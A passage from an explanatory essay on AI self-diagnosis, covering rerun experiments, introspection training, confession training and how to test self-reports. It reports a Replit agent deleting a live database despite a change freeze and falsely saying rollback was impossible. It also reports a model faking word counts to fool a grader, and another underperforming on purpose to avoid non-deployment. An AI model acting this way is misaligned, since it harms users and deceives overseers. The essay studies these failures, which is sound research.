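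The comparison with Claude is a little unfair to DeepSeek, since a model that is usually right has fewer errors to acknowledge. But Grok and GPT-4o were wrong about as often as DeepSeek and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes, so the difference seems to be in how the models describe errors, not in how many they make. DeepSeek also couldn't have learned from acknowledging its errors, because each session started afresh. Lee's evidence comes from only three short texts and a word count that doesn't separate self-criticism from other uses of "stereotype".

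DeepSeek's diagnosis may well have been true. It did tend to assign the formal answer to an adult, which "I stereotyped formal writing as older" describes reasonably well. But once Lee had revealed the ages, anyone could have reached the same diagnosis by comparing them with the guesses. To be useful, the diagnosis would also have to suggest a change that improves the judgment. Lee tried one such change by adding a sentence to the original request, telling the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience. GPT-5.6 rose from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek, which had named the bias after seeing the ages, went from 23% to 18% when warned beforehand, a difference small enough to be chance.

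In the experiment, Lee also found a cause without needing a model to report it, by changing one phrase and running the task again. When Lee introduced the texts as answers from "a community-college biology final", Claude's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Introducing them as a written survey had no such effect.

### An agent that said it had panicked

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. When he questioned it, the agent admitted to running commands without permission and said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. Tom's Hardware quoted it as saying it had "panicked instead of thinking" and reported that, when asked, it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100.

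Lemkin also asked about recovering the data. According to LatestLY, he said the agent told him a rollback was impossible in this case because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that says it covers "any database changes". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. NDTV reported that he said users could restore backups with one click and promised an investigation into what had happened.

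The agent's statements need different kinds of evidence. A log of its commands could show whether it had deleted the data. Nothing in the reports supports its claim that panic was the cause, and it could easily have picked up the word from people's accounts of their own disasters. The claim about the rollback concerns Replit's software rather than the agent itself, and the agent could have checked it by reading the documentation or testing the feature on a copy. This claim was the most dangerous of the three, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion.

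In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Goedecke argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a really bad idea. Lemkin had even asked the agent for an apology letter. A practical reason to avoid this is that the confession becomes part of the text that the model continues. A transcript full of panic makes further despair likely, so the model is more likely to write "everything is lost" than to check the backups calmly. Sarkar's objection to self-explanations supports the same conclusion, since the New York lawyers he discusses also asked a chatbot to vouch for its own work.

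Users can still learn something by questioning an agent about an unhelpful response. They can ask "Which commands did you run, and what did each return?" because the answer is in the agent's record. They can also ask "What could have caused this, and how could we test each possibility?" because models are good at supplying hypotheses. The mistake is to ask "Why did you do it?" and treat the reply as a first-hand account of the cause.

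### Testing a suspected cause

To test a suspected cause of an unhelpful response, a program can answer the same question again with only that cause removed. This *rerun with one change* can show what would have happened without the cause, which a transcript or a set of activations doesn't record. The program doesn't need to observe its own workings, so an assistant that can start fresh copies of itself could diagnose a fault it can't detect by introspection. Similarly, a person might learn that coffee is keeping her awake by giving it up for two weeks.

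Ma and colleagues built such a test for agents. Their system picks a step that may have caused the failure, edits the instruction or plan at that point, and reruns the task from there three times, keeping the earlier steps unchanged. The system treats the suspected cause as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edited instruction and still make no real progress. In one refuted case, the suspected cause was an agent's failure to find a file, but the agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing.

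Ma and colleagues tested 234 suspected causes of failure in web and research tasks by editing steps and rerunning the agents. The tests confirmed 49 causes, partly confirmed 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 remained unsettled, often because the agents couldn't carry out the edited instruction. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods in which the model criticises its finished answer and then tries to improve it. Neither method repaired any of 26 failed runs, while the reruns with edited steps succeeded 17.6% of the time on the same set.

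Such a success can still be luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed agent runs without changing anything. Even with the temperature set to zero to limit randomness, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once.

Within three plain reruns, the agents produced an accepted answer for 6.9% of the failures. When they were asked to reflect on their mistakes before each attempt, the figure was only 4.3%, so reflection didn't help and may have done harm. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the agents never obtained the weather records. After reflection, they replied that the rate could not be determined. In a plain rerun, they guessed 30% from general patterns. The grader accepted the guess, so the failure counted as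 repaired even though its cause, the missing records, remained.

To reduce the role of chance, Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded steps up to a suspicious point, then let the agents continue with a specific correction. One such attempt repaired 20.2% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for a single intervention at a random point without a diagnosis. Because they tested the choice of point and the advice together, either could account for the advantage, but chance is unlikely to explain it.

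### The contract case with ten reruns

The same method can distinguish between the possible reasons the woman received an overview instead of an explanation of clause 12. All numbers in this example are invented. When she asks what went wrong, the assistant replies that her contract is very long and that it may not have received the clause. That is plausible, but it could equally have overlooked her question, been too cautious about legal advice, or followed a habit of summarising long documents.

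She opens a new conversation for each rerun so her complaint and the assistant's excuse can't influence the result. She sends the original request ten times unchanged, then ten times with each of four changes. A reply counts as a success if it correctly explains what the clause requires of her.

| Change to the request | Suspected cause it removes | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 of 10 |
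| Paste the clause below the contract | Missing text | 2 of 10 |
| Repeat the question after the contract | Overlooked question | 2 of 10 |
| Say that she wants the wording explained and will make any legal decisions herself | Caution | 8 of 10 |
| Send only the page with the clause | Habit of summarising long documents | 3 of 10 |

One of the unchanged reruns succeeded, so if she had just asked the assistant to try again, she might have got a good answer and credited whatever explanation came with it. She also needed the unchanged reruns as a baseline for judging the changes. If a change had no effect, a gap as large as that between 1 and 8 successes would arise by chance about once in 180 experiments. Since she tried four changes, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck is at most about 2%. A gap as large as that between 1 and 3 would arise by chance more than half the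 time, so the shorter document may have helped a little or not at all.

The assistant's first explanation, that the clause had not arrived, was wrong. Pasting in the clause barely helped, and the eight successful replies to the request about legal decisions quoted it from the original file. Caution is the best-supported cause. The sentence she added might have worked only because it restated her request, but this is less likely because repeating the question had little effect.

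She can also estimate how likely it is that caution spoiled the particular answer she complained about. At these rates, 90 of every 100 original requests would fail, and 20 would still fail with the caution removed. At most 20 of the 90 failures would therefore have happened anyway, so caution made the difference in at least 70 of them, or

(0.9 − 0.2) / 0.9 ≈ 78%

Ten reruns give only rough estimates, and the true rates could be much higher or lower. But the estimates are a much better basis for choosing a fix than the assistant's excuse.

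The reruns don't show where the caution came from. The developer's standing instructions may include one to avoid legal advice, or training may have made the assistant wary. The woman can't see or remove the instructions, but the developer could run the same test without them. If the overviews continued, training would be the more likely source.

An assistant could carry out this whole procedure itself, but it would have to rerun the actual request, because newly written requests proved a poor guide in Blandfort and Pawar's study. It would also need an independent way to judge success, because an assistant that had misunderstood the clause could count ten wrong explanations as successes.

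### Where reruns fail

Some causes are outside the tester's control. Ma and colleagues' system left many cases unsettled because of problems with its tools. One agent could not jump to the bottom of a web page, and PDFs came back as empty summaries, so rewording its instructions could not have helped. After people added a scrolling tool and fixed the PDF handling, the system solved three previously unsettled cases. An assistant in this position can still report that its attempts to read the file return nothing, so the developer knows where to look.

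Conditions may also have changed by the time of the rerun. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia's server answered a request the first time but refused it during the replay because there had been too many requests. Companies may update their models without notice, too. When Li and colleagues repeated 2,783 decisions with one hosted model five days later, 96.3% of its choices were the same.

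Removing possible causes one at a time can give misleading results when several act together. Suppose the contract had arrived without the clause and the assistant was also too cautious to explain any clause. Fixing either problem alone would not improve the answer, because the other would remain, and the woman might wrongly rule out both. To be sure of catching such cases, she would have to test every combination. Four possible causes have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 160 requests at ten reruns each. Removing all four at once is more practical. If the answer improves, she can put them back one by one to see which of them makes it worse again.

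The opposite problem is that several different changes may each repair the same failure. Ma and colleagues found this in failed runs, and they doubt that it makes sense to look for the single step responsible. A successful edit shows that a change at that point was enough, but the original plan there may have been reasonable. The robot that got stuck beside its box had the same ambiguity, since changing either of two parts of its program could have fixed the problem. An edit may also fail because it is a poor remedy for a correctly identified cause.

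Rare failures take many runs to study. If the assistant gives a useless overview once in a hundred requests, ten unchanged reruns will probably all succeed, leaving no failures against which to test a change. Other failures are too harmful to repeat on a live system. To test why an agent deleted a database, a developer would need a copy of the data and a record of everything the agent had seen.

### What an honest diagnosis says

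An honest diagnosis separates what the program observed from what it inferred and what it doesn't know. The assistant could tell the woman that its answer had not addressed clause 12, although the clause was in the file. It could report that it explained the clause in 8 of 10 reruns that included a sentence saying she would make the legal decisions herself, and in 1 of 10 without that sentence. From this it could infer that excessive caution was probably the main cause. It should add that it doesn't know whether the caution came from its instructions or its training, or why two of the replies with the added sentence still failed.

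An honest diagnosis made before any reruns would be much shorter. The assistant could confirm from the conversation that it had received the clause and hadn't explained it. It could then name caution and a habit of summarising as possible causes, say that it had tested neither, and suggest the easiest test, which is for her to ask again and say that she only wants the wording explained. The Replit agent could have done the same by listing the commands it had run, admitting that it didn't know whether a rollback would work, and recommending that Lemkin try one on a copy.

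## Training a model to give better accounts of itself

Developers can try to train an assistant to diagnose its own answers honestly. Training requires examples of correct self-reports or a way to score them, and both are hard to get because nobody can tell what caused an ordinary answer just by reading it. Researchers have worked around this by introducing a cause themselves, running the model with and without a suspected cause, or having another model judge the report.

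The training also has to address the actual reason the assistant doesn't tell the woman that caution spoiled its answer. It may lack the information, because nothing it can draw on connects caution with the overview. Or it may have the information and leave it out, perhaps because nobody asked or because it has learned to avoid unflattering statements.

Asking in a different way can help tell these failures apart. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would misbehave, the estimates were almost unrelated to what the models did. When asked instead to choose which of two situations would make them misbehave more, the models made choices that correlated at .22 with their behaviour, so part of the failure was in stating an incriminating figure. But questions about AI assistants in general gave a correlation of .16, so much of the knowledge missing from their estimates was probably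 not specific to them.

### Reporting planted preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They set up 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, and gave each character random weights between −100 and +100 for five features of the options. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a condo. A character always picks the option with the higher score:

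score = weight₁ × feature₁ + … + weight₅ × feature₅

Suppose there were only two features, scaled from 0 to 1, and Macbeth's weights were −40 for quiet and +70 for high ceilings. A quiet condo with low ceilings (0.9 and 0.2) would score −36 + 14 = −22. A noisy one with high ceilings (0.3 and 0.8) would score −12 + 56 = 44, so Macbeth would buy the noisy one. Few people prefer noise, so a model could not guess these weights from common sense.

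The first round of fine-tuning showed the models 50 choices by each character but never the weights behind them. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and calculated the weights they were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state those weights. The stated weights correlated with the calculated ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with .10 and −.01 for the original models. So the models could describe their new preferences fairly well before anyone had trained them to.

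The second round trained the reports themselves. Each example paired a question about one character's weights with the planted weights as the correct answer. After 50 such examples, the correlations for the other 50 characters rose to .74 and .75. The reports also improved for new characters with no planted preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, where the models had to infer what he would like. For these characters, the correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

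That is a large gain on preferences that nobody had trained, though the questions had the same form as before. Common sense could also explain some of it. A model that chooses the cereal most people would expect can describe its choice from a general idea of what people like, and the training may have taught it to express that idea in numbers. Comparing the model with another that had received the same training would help settle this. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect, because planting the weights may also have disposed the models to state them.

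*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* describes a similar experiment on Qwen3 models, with no training in self-report. The largest model learned to make good choices before it could describe how it made them. Early in training, the weights behind its choices correlated at .82 with the planted weights, but its reports correlated at only .25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, these correlations were .92 and .83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report their weights accurately.

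The likely explanation is where the network stores the preferences. Preferences stored in a late layer can still guide a choice but may come too late for the parts of the network that would put them into words. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. A model may therefore fail to state a cause even though it stores the information and has no incentive to hide it.

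### Predicting the result of a rerun

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a model to answer questions about itself, taking the correct answers from experiments on the model rather than from behavior planted in it. In one of their three tasks, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", then the same questions without the hint. Each training example asked whether removing the hint would change the model's answer, and to what. Comparing the two runs gave the correct reply.

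Before this training, Qwen got both parts right 8.9% of the time and rarely predicted that the hint made any difference. Afterwards it was right 83.4% of the time on new questions. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the same training in predicting Qwen's answers, was right 58.1% of the time.

In the second task, the researchers replaced some of the activations for a text such as "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and the trained model had to predict how this would affect the answer. Qwen correctly predicted the effect on its own answers 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama predicting the effect on Qwen's answers.

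The third task was to describe what kind of text triggers a given activation pattern, such as the names of cities. The model under study was Llama 3.1 8B, and the correct descriptions came from an automated analysis of its activations. Llama scored 76.2 out of 100 on patterns it had not seen in training, and Qwen scored 70.3. But an earlier version of Llama scored 77.0 and the version trained for chat scored 77.1, so closely related models described Llama as well as it described itself. Li and colleagues found that the more similar two models' activations were, the better one could explain the other. The hint task did not include a closely related model for comparison, so similarity may account for some of Qwen's lead there too.

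Qwen might also have simulated how it would answer without the hint, as Binder and colleagues suggest their models did. That would be good enough here, because an assistant that could predict the result of a rerun would save the user from doing one. A bigger limitation is that training was separate for each task, so the results don't show whether learning to answer one kind of question helps with another.

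### Rewarding an explanation for mentioning what mattered

A model that can predict the effect of a hint may still leave it out when it explains its answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained prediction and explanation separately. They inserted either a stray word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and recorded whether the answer changed. In their illustrative example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says Jordan did it to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is added, the model says Jordan wanted to take the credit, and a faithful explanation of that answer would mention the secrecy.

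Some copies of the models learned from examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Other copies learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Each of these copies wrote several explanations of an answer and earned a point for each explanation that mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out an insertion that had not.

The measure of success, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between an insertion's changing the answer and the explanation's mentioning it. Suppose the results for 100 questions were as follows (the numbers are invented):

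| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The insertion changed the answer | a = 40 | b = 10 |
| The insertion made no difference | c = 10 | d = 40 |

The correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = (1600 − 100) / 2500 = 0.6

A perfect explainer would score 1. A model that mentioned every insertion would get a perfect score on a hint test, which uses only the top row, but here it would have no correlation and be scored as 0.

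Before training, the models scored close to zero. After reinforcement learning, Llama scored 0.664 on opinions and 0.536 on stray words, and Qwen scored 0.607 and 0.404. The gains carried over to other sets of questions, where the best score was 0.691, but hardly at all from one kind of insertion to the other. Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on stray words, but Qwen showed no comparable gain, and neither model showed one on stray words after training on opinions.

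The copies trained to answer yes or no also learned to detect which insertions had influenced them. But when they explained an answer, they still did not mention the influence, and often wrote that the word had not affected their decision. This is the clearest case of a model that could identify a cause when asked about it but did not mention it otherwise.

The exact scores are less certain. Cheah and colleagues report identical figures for the two kinds of training on opinions, and the same best score on new questions, which may be a mistake. They also recorded only once, before the training, which insertions mattered. If training changed a model's answers, an explanation could be given a point for naming an insertion that had influenced only the earlier version.

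### Training models to detect injections

Concept injection also provides correct answers to train on, because the researchers know what they injected and where. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained models to pick out which of ten sentences carries an injected concept, a task they had previously used as a test. Averaged over many layers and injection strengths, the smallest Llama model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Two larger models improved less, from 14.4% to 34.7% and from 16.8% to 28.3%.

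Hahami and colleagues also claim that the skill carried over to a task the models weren't trained on, choosing which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The smallest model's average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But guessing would give 50%, so the training mainly removed a tendency to choose the wrong sentence. At the best combination of layer and strength, the model's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so it must have done worse than chance at other settings to average only 52.2%. The two larger models stayed below 50% on average.

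Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, got much better results with Gemma 3 27B. They trained one version to report whether a concept had been injected and another to name the concept as well. They injected concepts only while the model processed the prompt, so the injection could not directly cause a word to appear in its reply. On 50 concepts not used in training, both versions detected every injection and gave no false alarms. The version trained to name concepts named 84.6% of them correctly.

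However, the skills did not transfer to other tasks. The version trained only to detect injections named 2.6% of the concepts, and the original model named none. Neither kind of training significantly improved the model's ability to think about a concept on request, or avoid thinking about it, while copying out a sentence.

Thompson and colleagues also asked a few questions about the injected concepts while telling the model not to name them. When asked whether "popes" were living or nonliving, the version trained to name concepts replied "Popes". It then called concrete and spears living, as did the other two versions. The model seems to have learned to name an injected concept without being able to reason about what it had detected, though with so few questions this is only suggestive.

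A model may not need much access to its own workings to detect an injection. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a linear probe to identify which of nine sentences they had altered. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. After a small part of the network's training, the probe reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of training, the model reached 89.6% without any practice at this task. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, but an ordinary cause of a poor answer, such as a habit of caution, may not.

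### Training models to admit faults

Developers can train a model to admit bad answers knowing only which answers were bad. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a school-level question, correctly in half of the conversations and incorrectly in the other half, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. After this training, it also admitted to goals that its instructions told it to conceal, which it had previously denied having. The training therefore carried over to a very different situation, but the model only had to state goals that were already written in its instructions.

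*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a more general method. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, the *confession*, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another for admitting what it did.

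In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't count reliably, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to mislead the grader. In its confession, it reports that it did not meet the requirement and that the first sentence does not appear to have 12 words.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model had nothing to confess. If it had broken an instruction in 20 of every 100 cases, it would have concealed or missed about 22% of its failures.

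The method does not require knowing whether the model obeyed, because the judge scores only the evidence in the confession. The model might therefore learn to fool the judge. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that an honest admission is usually easier to write and to check than a convincing lie. They tested this by using the same weak judge for answers and confessions on the word-counting task. The model increasingly tricked the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure.

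The argument is strongest when the model has cheated and can point to how. It is weaker for honest mistakes, because a confession can only report a fault that the model detects. In OpenAI's tests, almost all of the failures that confessions missed came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not detected. The training seems to have largely solved the problem of getting the model to report the faults it detects, at least in these tests, without solving the problem of detecting them.

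A confession also does not always explain why the model did what it admits to. In one test, the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, to see whether it would fail on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the cases counted as missed confessions, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. They also tested whether confessions help to reveal the influence of a hint or a bias, and a reader with the confession often did worse than one with the written reasoning. They suggest that this is because confessions are about breaking instructions, and being influenced by a hint does not break any.

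### How easily the habit disappears

Further training can unintentionally undo a model's habit of admitting failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model to report its failures on an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it further in 20 separate runs, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even changes in how the computer rounded its calculations could produce a difference this large.

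Feng and colleagues then looked for the step at which admissions fail. A model has to check its answer, start a report and complete the admission. In their main setting, the models nearly always reached a point where a report could begin, but differed in what they did next. Inserting the blank line that had come before reports in the training examples made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them more consistent. In this setting, a cue to start the report helped more than evidence of the failure did, although the experiment can't show whether a model that made no admission had recognised its mistake.

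Polite phrases behaved the same way. The models had learned to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when, and after further training some never said it and others said it 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Self-reports can therefore vary by chance when training doesn't address them. Feng and colleagues made admissions much more consistent by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour on failed puzzles, though the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

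### What developers' written guidance asks for

Developers also publish documents on how their models should behave. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be open about its confidence and reasoning. Claude may explore ideas freely before it answers, but its written reasoning should lead into the answer and reflect what really drives its behaviour. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant not to mislead users through false statements or deliberate omissions, and to be open about what it did and how confident it is.

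These rules mainly concern what a model states, so a model can follow them in good faith and still be wrong about itself, as Claude was when it said it had carried the 1. A model can't guarantee that its explanation matches a process it has no access to, but it can say when its explanation is a guess. Training that rewarded accurate statements of this kind would serve the aims of both documents better than rewarding only complete and confident explanations.

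### A convincing style or a narrow trick

The main objection to all this training is that it may teach a model what a good self-report sounds like without giving it more self-knowledge. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a false confession from a control model that had no planted bad habit. The confession is specific and sounds sinister, but it describes goals nobody had given the model, and the wording of the question largely determined the details. A reader could not have told from its style that it was false.

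Style can't explain the gains when researchers checked each report against a known answer, because a model can't produce the right weights for a new character or name a newly injected concept just by phrasing its reply well. Style is a more plausible explanation when a judge scores reports during training without knowing the truth. OpenAI's results partly address this concern, because the tests compared confessions with what the model had done, but they don't show how the method would work on faults that neither the model nor the judge can recognise.

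It is harder to rule out that the models learned a narrow trick. Every method that taught models to identify a new fact about themselves worked best on the kind of question used in training. Examining the network is one way to look for a more general ability. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* compares 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. It measures how much each trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of .34 in the accurate models and .08 in the inaccurate ones, as one would expect if accurate reports draw on the same information as the choices. But all the accurate models were built on a version that had been trained longer, so the measure may partly reflect the amount of training.

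Even a narrow trick could help the woman with the contract. A developer could run thousands of requests with and without a sentence saying that the user will make the legal decisions, then train the assistant to predict when the sentence would change its answer. The assistant might then correctly tell her that caution had made the overview worse. If the real cause were one the developer had not included in the training, the assistant might still blame caution, just as Meta-AQUA could mistake an unfamiliar failure for one in its library.

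## How to test whether a self-diagnosis is right and useful

A developer who has trained an assistant to explain its poor answers needs to test it on cases in which she already knows what went wrong. She can't judge the explanations just by reading them, because an assistant that has learned to give caution as the cause will do so fluently whether or not that is true. She also needs to check whether the explanations help people fix the answers.

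### Planting the cause

A *planted cause* is a source of error that experimenters introduce deliberately, such as a misleading hint or an injected concept, so that they know the right diagnosis in advance. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues fine-tune each copy of a model to have a different habit, such as downplaying medical problems. They then use the copies, paired with descriptions of their habits, as training examples. A tester could use such pairs to check a model's self-diagnosis against its known habit.

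To test the contract assistant, she could cut the document off before the clause, or put the question in the middle of a long message. She could also fine-tune one copy of the assistant to be wary of legal advice and another to summarise long documents.

A planted cause may not have caused the poor answer, since the assistant might have given the same overview without it. So the tester has to run each case several times with the planted cause and several times without it, and keep only the cases where it makes a clear difference. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses before and after each change to a prompt. They counted the claim that a change affected the model's behaviour as true if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as false if the difference was at most 15 points. Their false claims came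 from changes that an investigating model had selected as promising, so they were not obviously wrong.

### Sound answers and repeated questions

If every answer in the test were poor, an assistant could do well by accepting every complaint. The tester should therefore include sound answers, make the same complaint about them, and count how often the assistant invents a fault. Macar and colleagues apply a similar rule to concept injection, crediting a model with introspective awareness only if it reports an injection more often when there is one than when there isn't.

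It also helps to include cases where a known flaw is present but did not cause the poor answer. Testers could give the copy trained to be cautious a contract that lacks the clause, so that being bolder would not have helped. If the copy still gives caution as the reason, it is describing a general tendency rather than the cause of this failure.

Because a model's replies vary, the tester should ask for each diagnosis in several fresh conversations. Suppose there are five possible replies, four causes and "nothing was wrong", and she asks five times. A model that guesses at random is right 20% of the time on a single try, but the chance that it is right at least four times out of five is only

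5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.7%

A stable diagnosis can still be wrong. A model that diagnoses every failure as a truncated document is perfectly stable, but if the four causes are equally common, its diagnosis is correct for a quarter of failures.

### An outside observer

An assistant may correctly report that its document stopped at page 40, but anyone who read the conversation could have said the same. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* proposes a standard that excludes such reports. Under this standard, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

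The paper compares Comșa and Shanahan's weaker definition to a case in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused her report, but she hasn't introspected. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which builds on the stricter standard, contrasts this sort of knowledge with hunger, which people can notice without watching their own behaviour.

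The condition about computing matters because a third party with a copy of the model and unlimited computing could match almost any self-report by experiment. In the contract example, identifying caution as the likely cause took 50 requests. An assistant that named caution in a single reply would do the same job with much less computing. A fair test would compare it with another model that reads the same transcript and also gives a single reply.

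The result can depend on who the third party is. Even at the end of OLMo's training, the linear probe that Rubin and colleagues used located altered sentences more accurately than the model's own answers did. Once a developer with access to the activations has collected labelled examples and trained a probe, she may therefore have a method that is easy to run and beats the self-report, but a user does not have that option.

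An observer that has only the transcript can be hard to outperform. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 conversations with Gemma 3 27B and asked it to judge 1,294 claims about which prompt changes would alter Gemma's behaviour. Claude's AUROC was 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. They then let it use three tools that translate Gemma's activations into words or labelled concepts, but none improved its predictions.

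In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The observer noticed that "xqc" appeared only once in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and correctly suspected that Gemma had copied it. But one of the activation tools suggested that Gemma's activations were related to famous streamers, which led the observer to the wrong conclusion.

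Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to predict how such changes would affect its own behaviour. It did no better than a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen. Li, Guo and colleagues, however, found that Qwen did much better than Llama when the change was the removal of a hint. It is unclear why the results differ.

For a fair comparison, the tester should show the observer everything the assistant could read, including the developer's instructions and any written reasoning. Otherwise the assistant may do better only because it had more to read. If the tester planted the cause by fine-tuning, the same model without that fine-tuning is a particularly good observer, because it has nearly the same network and lacks only the planted habit.

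### Correct reports that bypass the state

A planted cause can also lead to a correct report without the model having detected anything. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe how. Experimenters hope that the influence runs

planted cause → internal state → report

but the planted cause may also affect the report directly:

planted cause → report

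In *causal bypassing*, a model's report about itself is accurate but isn't caused by what it describes. For example, fine-tuning that makes a model seek risks may also store the fact "I am risk-seeking". The model would then describe itself as risk-seeking even if it stopped seeking risks. Similarly, a hint in a prompt can change the model's answer and separately cause the model to mention the hint.

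Bypassing matters for an assistant because developers update their models. If an update removes the assistant's caution but leaves its stored belief that it is cautious, the assistant will keep attributing failures to caution when they now have other causes. A tester can check for this by training away the planted habit without mentioning it and then repeating the test, though the extra training might also change the stored belief.

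Morris and Plunkett recommend using interventions that change an internal state but could not plausibly produce a correct report about it except through that state. They thought only Lindsey's concept injection met this condition, because the injected pattern, such as one for bread, contains nothing about injections.

A reader commenting on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* suggested a possible route for such bypassing. If someone bet a playwright $1,000 that she couldn't work the word "aardvark" naturally into her play, she might write a scene in which a scientist stimulates a subject's brain and asks whether he feels anything. She would have the subject say yes so that he could then describe seeing an aardvark. An injected concept might similarly make a model say "yes" because that gives it an opening to mention the concept.

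Morris and Plunkett added a note to the post saying that the experiment might not avoid the problem after all. Lindsey then ran a quick check in which the model was told to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected no injection. Answering "no" now gave the model just as good an opportunity to bring up the injected concept, and the results were similar. The commenter considered this decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but wanted more experiments.

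Researchers in 2026 have tried to reduce or detect bypassing. Rubin and colleagues cite a study by Tang and others, who found that a model's accurate reports about an internal signal can depend on other information that tends to accompany the signal. Training on interventions reduced this dependence, probably because the accompanying information no longer gives the right answer when researchers change the signal alone.

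In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The trained models' explanations often matched their own current behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained to describe, which would not have happened if they had only memorised descriptions of the other models. This happened only when the explanations used for training stayed close enough to the trained models' own behaviour.

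*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* looks for parts of the network that a model uses both to make choices and to report its preferences. The researchers ranked the model's trained parts by their importance for one of these tasks. They then switched on only the top-ranked parts and measured how much of the training's effect on the other task returned. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts for the same effect than models that didn't. However, the related similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlap, so the method can distinguish groups of models but can't validate a single model, let alone a single diagnosis. The paper suggests that an accurate model with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", meaning one that is right about itself for unrelated reasons.

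### Whether acting on the diagnosis helps

A correct diagnosis may not help the user, so the tester should also check whether acting on it fixes the answer. She chooses a remedy for each cause in advance, such as pasting in the missing clause or repeating the question at the end. She then applies the remedy that matches the assistant's diagnosis and reruns the request in a new conversation. The *repair rate* is the share of failed answers this corrects.

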